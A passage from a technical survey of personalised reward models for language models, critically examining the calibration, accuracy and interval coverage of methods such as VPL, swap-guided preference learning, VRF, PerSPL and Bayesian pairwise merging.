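Collapse makes the uncertainty misleading. The encoder's distribution is as wide as the prior, which suggests that the model has no information about the user. But since z no longer affects the reward, every draw gives nearly the same prediction, so measuring uncertainty by how much predictions vary between draws would show almost none. Kim and Kim confirmed that z had become irrelevant by replacing it with random noise from the prior, which barely changed the likelihood of users' choices.

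A check of pooled calibration could easily miss all this, because a collapsed model is in effect a shared Bradley–Terry model and has the weakness described in the first section.

### Reversing every answer

To test whether the encoder uses a person's answers, Kim and Kim create an opposite user by exchanging the chosen and rejected responses in every reference comparison. The texts stay the same, so any change in the encoder's output must come from the choices. They ran this test on Pets with two language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the original and swapped outputs shrank to zero during training, in both the means and the variances. With Llama-3.2-3B, the means came out with opposite signs and the variances hardly changed. (The larger model still averaged 75.3% accuracy on Pets, against 60.7% for a shared model, which is hard to square with complete collapse. The two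 results may come from different values of β.)

Bayesian inference would produce the mirrored pattern in the simpler model σ(w·Δφ). With a normal prior centred on zero, reversing every answer reflects the posterior for w around zero and leaves its width unchanged. The width should stay the same because reversing every answer leaves the user just as inconsistent as before.

Kim and Kim also count active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably across the evaluation data. This is a weaker check, because the means can vary with the texts in a user's comparisons even if they don't depend on the user's choices. On UF-P-2 with the smaller language model, VPL had no active units at β = 3×10⁻⁷ and 88% active at 3×10⁻⁶, yet its accuracy was 62.0% and 62.4% respectively, about the same as the shared model's 62.3%. The collapse occurred with the weaker KL penalty. An excessive penalty,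 the usual explanation, would have caused it at the larger β instead, so the result supports the idea that the reward model learns to do without z.

Passing the swap test shows that the user's answers affect the encoder's output. It doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability that a user will choose the concise response, and a 1% probability for the swapped user. The two predictions mirror each other perfectly, even if the true rate is 71%. Reversing half of a steady user's answers would be more informative about calibration, since the predictions should then move towards 50%. (The section on few-shot preference optimisation covers a similar label-reversal test for models that take the comparisons in their prompt.)

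### Swap-guided preference learning

The remedy that Kim and Kim propose, swap-guided preference learning, builds the mirrored pattern into training. It adds a guidance loss to the VPL objective:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the encoder's list of means, ℓ is the list of log-variances, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The loss is zero when the swapped means point in exactly the opposite direction and the log-variances point in the same direction. The number η, set to 0.1, balances the two parts. A cosine doesn't depend on length, so the loss doesn't control how far apart a user and their opposite are, and it doesn't directly control how confident the predictions are.

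A normalising flow then reshapes the Gaussian through two reversible transformations, which can give it several peaks. Each transformation multiplies z by a scale and adds a shift. The encoder also produces a summary c of the comparisons, which Kim and Kim split into two parts. One part, ½(c − c_swap), changes sign when the answers are reversed and controls the shift. The other, ½(c + c_swap), stays the same and controls the scale. They prove that this gives a tighter upper bound on departures from the mirrored pattern than an ordinary flow does, although a tighter bound doesn't guarantee smaller departures.

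The last component, adaptive latent conditioning, changes how the reward model uses z. VPL appends z to the response's embedding. Here, z determines a scale and a shift for each number in the embedding, so it can strengthen or weaken particular features of the response. Kim and Kim say that z has less influence when the evidence about the user is unclear. Calibration would need this, but they don't measure whether the probabilities change accordingly.

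The baselines are a shared Bradley–Terry model, VPL and distributional preference learning (DPL), which estimates how scores for a response vary across the population but doesn't adapt to individuals. The table gives accuracy with up to eight comparisons per simulated user.

| Method | UF-P-2, 3B model | UF-P-2, 8B model | UF-P-4, 3B model | UF-P-4, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
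| DPL | 62.2% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at every β tested and did no better than the shared model, while the swap-guided method gained four to five points. On UF-P-2, the gain was only about one point. The shared model scored 62% on UF-P-2, compared with about 50% in the original experiments, which suggests that this version of the dataset includes pairs on which the two users agree.

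The flow seems to matter most. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, VPL stayed collapsed at about 57% accuracy with only the guidance loss or only the conditioning, but reached 59.1% with only the flow. Adding either of the others to the flow raised accuracy to about 62.1%. The guidance loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy by three points.

With only two to four comparisons per user, the advantage over the shared model shrank from 4.5 to 1.2 points. Preventing collapse evidently doesn't make up for having few answers.

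Kim and Kim also reversed a quarter of the preference pairs, and accuracy on UF-P-4 barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%. The target choices presumably weren't reversed, because otherwise a model that identified the underlying preference 61.6% of the time would have matched only 55.8% of them. The test therefore measures how well the method recovers a fixed preference from noisy answers. A real person's next choice is noisy too. If someone departs from their underlying preference a quarter of the time, a calibrated prediction of their next choice should never exceed 75%, even when the model has inferred that preference exactly.

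Kim and Kim do not report calibration, and their objective gives some reason to doubt that the model is well calibrated. They set β to 3×10⁻⁶ on these datasets, which by the earlier rule is like counting each answer more than 300,000 times. Even without collapse, the width of the resulting distribution is therefore unlikely to reflect how much remains unknown about a user's preferences after a few answers. Lee and colleagues measure calibration for a later variational method with shared preference bases (see the next section).

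In Poddar and colleagues' version of Pets, the reference comparisons are all between dogs and cats, so reversing a user's choices produces a user of the other type. But comparisons from real people often include a response that nearly everybody would reject. Reversing those choices describes a person who prefers bad answers, and it is unclear whether training the encoder on such people helps it to distinguish between real ones.

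### Few-shot steerable alignment

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, treat each user's reward function as a random draw from a population of such functions. They use a neural process, a network that learns to go straight from a few observations to predictions. As in Meta Reward Modeling, training reduces the negative log-likelihood of choices outside the reference comparisons. In the general form of the method, the prediction averages over everything the user might be like:

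P(a preferred to b | D) = ∫ P(a preferred to b | z) p(z | D) dz

Averaging over z makes the prediction less extreme when the answers fit very different users. However, Kobalczyk and colleagues' version replaces the distribution over z with a single vector. The network computes this vector from the average of the encoded comparisons, so one choice and ten identical copies of it give the same vector and the same probability. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* puts a Beta prior on the preference probability itself, and this distribution would narrow as the answers accumulated.

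On synthetic data with two types of user, accuracy rose from 75.2% with no comparisons to 80.0% with one, 93.6% with five and 97.2% with ten. These users never contradict themselves, so the figures show how quickly the model can identify a type when the answers are reliable.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also work out how much a single answer can reveal. Suppose half the users always choose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the two scores have correlation ρ. The best possible guess about the user's type after one comparison is wrong with probability

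¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The formula holds because a comparison separates the types only if they would choose differently. Otherwise, any guess is wrong half the time. The error rises from 0 at ρ = −1, where the types always disagree, to 50% at ρ = 1, where they never do. At ρ = 0.7 they disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and the error is 37%. With five comparisons, there is still a 24% chance that none separates the types, so the error would be 12%.

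An encoder should stay close to the prior in those cases, so a wide distribution for one user does not prove collapse. But such pairs may contribute to collapse during training. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that a model was much worse at distinguishing users who favour helpfulness from users who favour honesty when the two groups disagreed on only half of the training pairs than when they disagreed on three quarters or all of them. In UF-P-4, any two of the four users likewise agree on many of the pairs.

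## Variational reward factorisation: calibration measured with few comparisons

Lee and colleagues propose variational reward factorisation (VRF), which combines an encoder like VPL's with the shared base rewards of reward factorisation. They measure its calibration as well as its accuracy. On PRISM, which has real users, VRF's probabilities are clearly better than those of a shared Bradley–Terry model. The paper's explanation for this is less certain, because the variance that moderates VRF's predictions doesn't measure how few answers a user has given.

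### From comparisons to weights

VRF's encoder turns each reference comparison into its own Gaussian. It takes in the average of the two responses' embeddings, which represents their shared content, and the difference between them, which represents the direction of the choice. For each of 64 dimensions it returns a mean m_i and a variance v_i. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians together to get one distribution for the user:

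v_user = 1 / Σ(1/v_i)

m_user = v_user · Σ(m_i/v_i)

A comparison with a small variance counts for more, and every further comparison narrows the result.

The variance shrinks with each comparison whether or not the user's answers agree. Suppose that choosing a formal response gives a mean of +1 in some dimension, choosing a casual one gives −1, and each comparison has a variance of 1. After four comparisons, the variance is 0.25 both for a user who always picks the formal response, whose mean is +1, and for a user who picks each style twice, whose mean is 0. A user who switched from formal to casual halfway through also gets a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, because the formula doesn't use the timing of the choices. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

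The paper says that varied preferences lead to a wider distribution, and gives the example of two PRISM users with ten reference comparisons each. The user whose choices spread over five styles had a wider distribution than the user whose choices concentrated on two. Under the formula, this can only happen if the encoder gave larger variances to the first user's individual comparisons. It may have learned to do that, but two users are not much evidence.

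The next step compares the user with 8 or 12 shared Gaussians, one for each base reward function. VRF measures how far apart two Gaussians are by the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is

d_k = (‖m_user − m_k‖² + ‖s_user − s_k‖²) / 64

where m_k and s_k are the means and standard deviations of base k, and s_user is the square root of v_user. The weight on base k is proportional to exp(−d_k/T), with T fixed at 0.1 or 1. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe and PAL, but VRF needs no fitting for each new user. Computing them takes 0.6 milliseconds, against 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

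The width of the user's distribution may have little effect on these weights. If all the bases are equally wide, the second term adds the same amount to every distance and cancels out. A user with one answer then gets the same weights as a user with a hundred, if their means are the same. If the bases differ in width, an uncertain user's weights shift towards the wider ones, which may spread the weights out or concentrate them. The width affects the prediction only through these weights, because VRF doesn't average its predictions over draws from the user's distribution.

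### From weights to a probability

LoRe would put the weighted reward difference straight into the logistic function. VRF treats the difference as uncertain, with mean μ = w·Δφ and variance

s² = Σ w_k (Δφ_k − μ)²

The variance is large when bases that carry weight for this user disagree about the two responses. Averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian with this mean and variance has no exact formula, so VRF uses a standard approximation:

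P(a preferred to b) ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose a user has equal weights on two bases. In one comparison, the bases score response a higher than response b by 2.3 and 1.7 points. In another, the first base scores a higher by 5 points and the second scores b higher by 1. The mean difference is 2 in both cases, so the ordinary formula gives an 88% probability that the user prefers a in both. VRF gives 88% for the first comparison, where s² is 0.09, and 72% for the second, where s² is 9.

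The correction also limits the effect of inflated scores. If training multiplied every reward by a hundred, the ordinary formula would give practically 100% for both comparisons, but VRF's probability for the second could never exceed 74%, because s grows along with μ. This is probably useful, since overtrained reward models tend to give scores that are too far apart.

VRF's 72% may be too low or too high, depending on what the equal weights mean. If the user values both qualities equally, which a thousand answers may have confirmed, the Bradley–Terry probability is 88% and VRF is underconfident. If the user is one of two types and the model can't tell which, the right forecast is the average of 99% and 27%, or 63%, and VRF is overconfident. VRF combines a mean that fits the first interpretation with a variance that fits the second. Training can partly compensate, because it adjusts the base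 functions with the correction in place.

If a user has answered only once and their weights fall almost entirely on the first base, s² is close to zero on every comparison, as Lee and colleagues prove for weights concentrated on a single base. VRF then gives a 99% probability for the second comparison and does not adjust for having seen only one answer. A user with many answers and a well-established mixture of tastes gets a larger correction.

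Contradictory answers can raise s², but they don't always. The user who picked each style twice is halfway between a formal base and a casual one, so the weights are equal and the predictions are moderate wherever those bases disagree. But if there is also a neutral base at the midpoint, it gets more than 99.9% of the weight in a one-dimensional version of the example with bases of equal width and T at 0.1, and the user's contradictions look like a firm preference for neutral prose.

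### Accuracy, and two sets of runs that disagree

On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, averaged over seen and unseen users, against 60.1% for a shared Bradley–Terry model. PAL got 60.8%, LoRe 60.0% and VPL 59.2%. Cai and colleagues also found that LoRe does no better than a shared model on this dataset.

VRF's lead over PAL, the best older method in this test, was largest, at 1.9 points, when unseen users had only one reference comparison. One choice reveals little about a real person, so the lead probably comes mostly from better predictions for people the model has very little information about, and less from inferring individual preferences more accurately.

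The gain was larger on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, where each simulated user puts nearly all their weight on one of the ten reward models. VRF averaged 95.3% there, and the shared model averaged 90.4%. The shared model can score this well while ignoring the user partly because each comparison is between the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, and different reward models will often agree on such pairs.

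VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all averaged less than the shared model in these runs. *PerSPL* contains a separate set of runs with the same kind of simulated users and the same numbers of comparisons, 45 for each seen user and 9 for each unseen one. It gives a different ranking:

| Method | Lee and colleagues, seen | Lee and colleagues, unseen | *PerSPL*, seen | *PerSPL*, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
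| Shared Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 90.5% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | not run | not run |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | not run | not run |

LoRe scores one or two points below the shared model in the first set of runs and about ten points above it in the second. Lee and colleagues trained all the parameters of a small language model on 1,000 seen users. *PerSPL* used 100 seen users and, for LoRe and the shared model, trained only a small reward head on fixed embeddings from a larger reward model. These differences may explain why the shared model did so much worse, but it is unclear why LoRe did better. Neither set of runs is enough to conclude whether factorisation helps.

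PReF's result is easier to interpret. PReF scored four points above the shared model on seen users but nine points below it on unseen ones, as one would expect if about eight loosely penalised weights overfit nine answers.

### The calibration results

Lee and colleagues compare VRF's calibration with that of the shared Bradley–Terry model, using ten bins for ECE. Lower is better throughout.

| Dataset | ECE, shared model | ECE, VRF | NLL, shared model | NLL, VRF |
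|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per seen user | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per seen user | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

The PRISM result is the most convincing because ECE fell by 0.058, several times the variation between training runs. On PersonalLLM, VRF's ECE varied between runs by almost as much as its average, so the drop from 0.016 to 0.010 could be chance. The slight increase on the larger TL;DR set could also be chance.

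A model that always predicts 50% has an NLL of 0.693. On TL;DR with 150 training comparisons, both models do worse than that, even though both pick the right summary more than 60% of the time. VRF's accuracy was 62.9% and its NLL was 0.72. If it had always assigned 63% to the summary it favoured, its NLL would have been 0.66, so its probabilities must often be far too extreme.

On PRISM, VRF's log loss is 0.635, better than the 0.665 it would get by assigning 62% confidence to every pick. Its more confident predictions come true more often. The shared model's log loss is 0.686, worse than the 0.673 it would get by assigning 60% confidence to every pick.

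### Does the variance deserve the credit?

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variance term, which they say prevents overconfidence when observations of a user's preferences are limited. They note that on TL;DR the gain was larger with 100 training comparisons per seen user than with 150. But this test included no one with few comparisons, since unseen annotators had 50 reference comparisons in both settings and seen annotators had all 100 or 150. The amount of data used to train the base functions also differed, about 2,000 comparisons in one setting and 3,000 in the other, which could by itself affect calibration.

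The published figures also combine seen and unseen users, so half of the evidence on PersonalLLM comes from users with 45 reference comparisons. PRISM is the only dataset where both groups had only about nine, and even there opposite errors can cancel when the results are combined. Lee and colleagues sorted unseen PRISM users into three groups by the width of their distributions, and VRF had the highest accuracy in each. They report only accuracy for these groups, though calibration would have shown whether the width is informative.

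Lee and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty gives more reliable predictions than point estimates of a user's weights. Comparing VRF with the shared model can't establish this, because the shared model has no user weights. They also ran LoRe and PReF, which do use point estimates, but didn't report the calibration of either.

A more direct test would be VRF without the variance term. Lee and colleagues trained this variant, and its accuracy on PRISM was 58.2%, below the shared model's. Dividing μ by a positive number never changes which response comes out ahead, so the loss must arise in training, where the correction reduces the influence of comparisons with a large s². Calibration figures for the same variant would show how much of the ECE improvement comes from the variance. They are missing. (Replacing the product of Gaussians with a simple average cost only 0.7 points on PRISM,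 so the precision weighting seems to matter much less.)

The comparison also leaves out the cheapest remedy for an overconfident model, which is to rescale its scores after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a general reward model on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, does this with two numbers:

confidence = σ(a · score difference + b)

This is Platt scaling, which gave an ECE of 0.028 when fitted on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. The datasets are too different for the similarity to VRF's 0.027 on PRISM to mean much. For personal preferences b should be zero, or the probability would depend on which response comes first. A single number a, fitted on held-out comparisons from other users, might remove much of the shared model's overconfidence on PRISM. No one has tried this yet, so we don't know how much of VRF's advantage would remain.

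### Uncertainty about the base functions

VRF takes its base functions as given once training ends. On TL;DR, it learns them from the choices of 20 annotators, so errors in the functions may contribute more to the overconfidence than errors in any user's weights. *RewardUQ* examines the corresponding problem for general reward models, which don't distinguish between users. It compares four ways of putting an interval around each response's score. The first trains several small reward heads, the second trains several sets of adapter weights, and both measure how much the resulting scores differ. The third switches off random parts of the network, and the fourth puts a Bayesian posterior on the final layer.

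None of the four methods was consistently best. The choice of pretrained model and its size mattered more, and models already tuned for reward prediction were the better starting point. The comparison kept only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, which probably made the methods look more alike. On a separate benchmark, ECE was mostly below 0.10, which suggests that good calibration carries over only roughly to new prompts for models trained on 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons.

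*RewardUQ* also tests the intervals. One measure is whether observed frequencies stay within the stated bounds on the probability. Very wide bounds would always pass, so a second measure counts confident mistakes, where the intervals of the two responses don't overlap and the model scores the wrong one higher. Both measures would suit personal models. A model given three answers from a user should seldom produce intervals that don't overlap, and confident mistakes should not become more common as the number of answers falls.

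The Bayesian final layer suggests a way to fix VRF. Its uncertainty has nearly the same form as √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), the quantity PReF uses to select questions, which shrinks as informative answers accumulate. Replacing s² in VRF's formula with the square of this quantity would produce a correction that is large for new users and shrinks as they answer more questions. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues try this combination.

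### A separate curve for each user

*PerSPL* labels extra responses for training with a per-user curve, which needs scores that are comparable across prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it constrains only the difference between the two scores in a pair. If the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another, the model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far higher than the chosen response to the second. *PerSPL* therefore penalises pairs whose average score is far from zero.

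It then collects the scores from the user's comparisons, marks each as chosen or rejected, and uses isotonic regression to fit the best curve that never falls as the score rises. With few comparisons, this tends to give extreme values. If a user has made five comparisons and every chosen response scores above every rejected one, the best curve is a single step from 0 to 100%. Swapping the lowest chosen score with the highest rejected score changes the curve to 50% at those two scores but leaves it at 0 or 100% at all the others. The model has also trained on these same comparisons, so the chosen and rejected scores will look better separated than they would on new comparisons.

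The curve also leaves out the alternative in each pair. It therefore doesn't give the probability that a user prefers one response to another, because a good response can be paired with a better one.

An extra response enters training only if the curve puts it above a threshold, such as 80%, or below the matching lower limit. On HelpSteer2, where simulated users weight human ratings of five qualities, changing the threshold from 50% to 90% changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The threshold would probably matter more if the stated confidence were a good guide to which labels are right. The effect may be small because the curves have few intermediate values.

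Another test on HelpSteer2 reversed some of the simulated users' answers. The method's lead over Meta Reward Modeling grew as more answers were reversed, reaching 5.1 points at 40% and 6.7 points at 50%. At 50%, the answers contain no information about what a user prefers, so the 6.7-point lead can't come from learning preferences. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the curves flattened as the answers became less reliable.

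The results on real people are better evidence that the extra responses help. They come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The method predicted 81.0% of choices correctly with 12 comparisons from each unseen user, compared with 78.1% for a shared Bradley–Terry model. That test had only 38 users in all, and *PerSPL* reports no ECE, Brier score or NLL for its predictions.

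With so few answers, a less flexible correction is probably safer. In Raj's slope-and-offset fit, the offset cancels when two responses are compared, so only the slope has to be estimated for each person. However, Raj estimates the slopes from PRISM's 100-point ratings, which contain more information than choices between two responses. A slope fitted to a dozen choices would therefore need a stronger pull towards the population average.

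## Bayesian pairwise merging: how often its intervals contain the true weights

Shen and colleagues' Bayesian pairwise merging (BPM) estimates a full posterior over a user's weights and temperature. VRF's calibration results concerned predicted choices, whereas the main test of BPM's uncertainty measures how often a 90% interval contains a weight's true value. It does so close to 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence, because intervals that ignore the user's answers do just as well.

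### Merging models trained for one quality each

BPM builds a language model for the user instead of choosing among finished responses. It starts from a library of experts, which are copies of one base model that have each had extra training for a single quality, such as coherence or vivid imagery. The personal model's parameters are a weighted average of the experts' parameters:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Lθ_L

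Here L is the number of experts, and the proportions λ are non-negative and sum to one. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of combining experts in *Rewarded soups* and found that averaging works if all the experts start from the same pretrained model. *Personalized Soups* (2023) applied a similar idea to conflicting personal preferences. Shen and colleagues add a way to infer the proportions from a user's comparisons.

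BPM estimates how much the user cares about each quality and, as a shortcut, gives the matching expert that share of the merge. Rame and colleagues prove that, if the merges cover all the best available trade-offs, some set of proportions is optimal for each user. They do not prove that these proportions equal the user's weights, although using the weights worked well in their experiments.

### From choices to a posterior

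Write d_i for the list of quality differences between the two responses in comparison i, rescaled so that its largest entry is 1 or −1, and z_i for the user's choice, which is +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. The likelihood of the user's answers is

Π σ(z_i w·d_i / τ)

and the priors are

w ~ Dirichlet(s, …, s), ln τ ~ Normal(ln 2, 1)

A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each quality has an average weight of 1/L, and s controls the spread. At s = 1 every combination of weights is equally likely, while a smaller s gives more probability to users who care about only a few qualities. Shen and colleagues set s from correlations between the quality scores, before seeing any choices. The value was about 0.2 for radiology summaries (29 experts), 0.25 for image captions (21) and 1 for short stories (16).

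The prior on τ makes BPM's predictions cautious. The prior's median is 2, and at that temperature no prediction can exceed 62%. Suppose the only two qualities are concision and detail, all weightings are equally likely beforehand, and every comparison is between a concise response and a detailed one. After three concise choices in a row, BPM would give about a 60% probability of a fourth, and after ten it would give about an 86% probability of another. In the earlier example, PReF with a penalty of 0.02 reached 98% after three agreeing answers.

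The posterior has no simple formula, so BPM draws 8,000 samples of w and τ from it with a standard algorithm. BPM uses the average of the sampled weights as the merge proportions, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval for each weight. With no answers, the average is 1/L for every quality, so BPM returns an equal merge.

The rescaling hurts calibration because it keeps the direction of the difference between two responses but discards its size. A pair of nearly identical responses can get the same d as a pair that differs enormously. BPM then gives both pairs the same probability, although people are presumably less consistent when the responses are close.

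### Trade-offs that no comparison tests

Suppose the two qualities are concision and clarity, and in every comparison one response leads by one point on both. Whatever the weight v on concision, the weighted lead is

v·1 + (1 − v)·1 = 1

The likelihood doesn't contain v, so a thousand such comparisons leave its posterior the same as its prior. They can still be used to estimate τ, which is about 0.5 if the user picks the better response 88% of the time. But when a response that is a point clearer is compared with one that is a point more concise, the probability that the user picks the more concise one could be anything from 12% to 88%.

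If the better response always leads by 1 point on concision and 0.5 on clarity, the weighted lead depends on v, but v and τ are confounded. A user with all their weight on concision and a τ of 0.5 makes the same choices as a user with all their weight on clarity and a τ of 0.25. Separating v from τ requires comparisons in which the ratio of the concision lead to the clarity lead varies.

L qualities involve L − 1 independent trade-offs, and Shen and colleagues prove that n comparisons give direct information about at most n of them. Radiology summaries involve 28 trade-offs, so ten comparisons give no direct information about at least 18 of them, and the estimates of those depend on the prior.

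One remedy is to choose comparisons for what they would reveal about the user's trade-offs, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*. Their method tracks the weightings consistent with the user's past choices and drops any response that another candidate beats under all of them. It then presents the user with a pair for which the weightings give the most conflicting preferences. In tests with a language model as the user, the resulting model won 60.7% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, compared with 59.0% when the pairs were drawn at random from the responses left after filtering.

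This method treats past answers as hard limits on the weights, so it doesn't produce a probability for the next choice. It also discards any answer that clearly conflicts with every remaining weighting. This protects it from a user's slips, but could also make it slow to detect a change in the user's preferences.

### Simulated personas and their wins

Nearly all the users in Shen and colleagues' tests are personas that a language model plays from written descriptions. One is an emergency clinician who wants the urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible, and another is a ward clinician who minds omissions more than length. Summaries and captions have six personas each, and stories have seven. BPM receives the personas' choices but not their descriptions.

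After 100 comparisons per persona, the personal models beat an equal merge in 91.7% of decided judgments on summaries, 77.1% on captions and 64.3% on stories. They also beat it on all three tasks after 10 comparisons. The same language model, playing the same persona, judged the test outputs.

These percentages leave out ties and judgments that changed when the two responses swapped places. Counting both as half a win lowers the figures to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%. The advantage remains, but it is much smaller on summaries. The personas are also sensitive to wording. When the ward clinician's description was paraphrased, the model fitted to the original ward persona lost most decided judgments to the emergency clinician's model.

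Shen and colleagues applied the same filter to the comparisons used for fitting. They showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if the persona chose the same response twice, so 100 comparisons required at least 200 judgments. The remaining judgments were very consistent. When they re-evaluated 451 pairs of summaries about thirteen hours later, at least 99.6% of the judgments decided both times were unchanged.

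The tests therefore contain hardly any response instability, so they barely test BPM's separate temperature for each user, which should help it recognise someone who answers erratically. The filter could even make BPM overconfident with real people. Suppose a user makes the predicted choice 90% of the time on two thirds of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, where the options are close. A model fitted only to the pairs the user is sure about would learn to predict these choices with 90% probability. Since BPM discards the size of the differences, it may assign 90% to the close pairs too, and its predictions would then be right only 77% of the time overall.

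The one test with human choices used a single annotator, who was also an author and knew the hypothesis. The annotator chose captions first as an editor of children's picture books and then as a magazine editor, making about 100 comparisons in each role. In blind tests on new images, the fitted models won 85% and 92% of decided comparisons against an equal merge. This shows that BPM can fit the preferences of a role someone was told to play, but it is little evidence of how well BPM handles people's own preferences.

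### What 89% coverage means

To measure coverage, Shen and colleagues drew weights and a temperature from BPM's own prior, simulated choices with its own likelihood, and checked whether the 90% intervals contained the drawn values. The intervals are for w/τ, the weights divided by the temperature. The table shows averages over the three tasks, with 100 simulated users per task and budget.

| Source of the 90% interval | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Width, 10 comparisons | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Width, 25 comparisons |
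|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPM's posterior | 88.9% | 0.18 | 89.2% | 0.19 |
| BPM's prior, ignoring the answers | 89.8% | 0.17 | 89.9% | 0.17 |
| Maximum likelihood, refitted to resampled answers | 53.1% | 11.1 | 61.6% | 9.0 |
| Penalised regression, with a normal approximation | 99.9% | 3.1 | 99.7% | 2.8 |

BPM's intervals are better than those built around point estimates of the weights. After 10 comparisons, the penalised regression, which uses nearly the same matrix as PReF's H, gives intervals about seventeen times as wide as BPM's.

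But the simulation makes good coverage almost automatic. If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the answers from the likelihood, the posterior is by definition the distribution of the true weights given the answers. Its 90% intervals must then contain the true weights 90% of the time on average, for any prior and any number of comparisons. The test is worth doing because it can catch mistakes in the code or the sampling, but it can't show that the prior or the likelihood describes real people.

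Coverage also can't show that BPM learned anything from the answers. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on a single weight, a method that always returns the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 has exactly 90% coverage. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) discuss this weakness in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. The usual checks use only the parameters, so a supposed posterior identical to the prior passes them all. Modrák and colleagues recommend also checking a quantity that depends on the data, especially the likelihood. For BPM, this would mean comparing the probability of the user's answers under the true weights and temperature with their probability under draws from the posterior. If the draws ignored the answers, the true values would too often give the answers a higher probability than the draws did. Shen and colleagues don't report this check.

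They do report the intervals from the prior alone, and acknowledge that the test gives no evidence that feedback narrowed them. The intervals for w/τ were slightly wider with the users' answers than without them, perhaps because evidence that a user is steady lowers the estimate of τ and so raises that of w/τ. In further simulations with 10, 25 and 100 comparisons, the intervals for the weights themselves were 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's.

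BPM's posterior can still differ from its prior, because comparisons can be informative about a combination of weights while leaving each weight uncertain. Ten of the 29 qualities for summaries measure how closely the text matches a reference, and four of these are versions of the same metric. A user's choices may show that the weights of these four sum to 0.4 without showing how that total is divided. Each weight then has a wide interval, but predictions are precise wherever the four scores move together. Shen and colleagues publish no ECE or NLL for held-out choices, so it is unclear whether BPM's probabilities are right.

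### When the prior is wrong

The further simulations each changed one assumption. When the Dirichlet prior used for fitting had twice the correct s, coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%, and even 100 comparisons didn't correct it. When Shen and colleagues reversed 15% of the simulated answers at random, coverage stayed between 87% and 91%. Intervals from the prior alone would have kept their 90% coverage even if every answer had been reversed, so this result doesn't show that the method is robust to inconsistent users.

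The most worrying result concerns users with a few strong preferences. Shen and colleagues simulated users with a weight of 0.3 on each of three qualities and the remaining 0.1 spread over all the others. On stories, average coverage was between 81.1% and 81.4%. Stories have 16 qualities, and 13 out of 16 is 81.25%, so the intervals probably missed the three large weights nearly every time and contained nearly all the small ones.

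The results for users with a weight of 0.8 on one quality fit the same pattern. Coverage ranged from 93.6% to 96.6% across the tasks, which looks better than nominal. If the intervals missed only the large weight, coverage would be 15/16 (93.8%) on stories and 28/29 (96.6%) on summaries. Shen and colleagues warn that the average can hide intervals that miss large weights, but they don't report coverage for those weights separately.

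The prior explains this. For stories, its 90% interval for any one weight ends at about 0.18, so a weight of 0.3 is outside the interval before the user has answered anything, and it stays outside because the answers barely change the intervals. Users with three strong preferences are not unusual, and coverage averaged over all the weights is a poor measure of how well the intervals work for them. Reporting coverage separately for each user's largest weights would be an easy improvement.

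### Stable weights and preferred outputs

Shen and colleagues also fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, without the priors. To measure stability, they fitted each persona three times on different samples of its comparisons and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights. This distance is 0 if two fits agree exactly and 2 if they put all their weight on different qualities. The table shows the results with 100 comparisons.

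| Task | Distance between fits, BPM | Distance between fits, maximum likelihood | Decided judgments in which maximum likelihood beat BPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.47 | 0.81 | 71.6% |
| Captions | 0.31 | 0.98 | 55.3% |
| Stories | 0.39 | 0.82 | 56.6% |

Maximum likelihood gave less stable weights, but the personas preferred its outputs.

Both can be true because different weights may produce similar text. Suppose a persona wants short summaries, and two of the 29 experts write them. Maximum likelihood might put a weight of 0.8 on one expert after the first sample and 0.8 on the other after the second. The distance between the fits is then 1.6, but both merged models write short summaries. BPM might give each of these experts a weight of 0.1 both times. The weights don't change, but the summaries may be only slightly shorter than those of an equal merge. An equal merge is the most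 stable option because its weights don't depend on the user's preferences.

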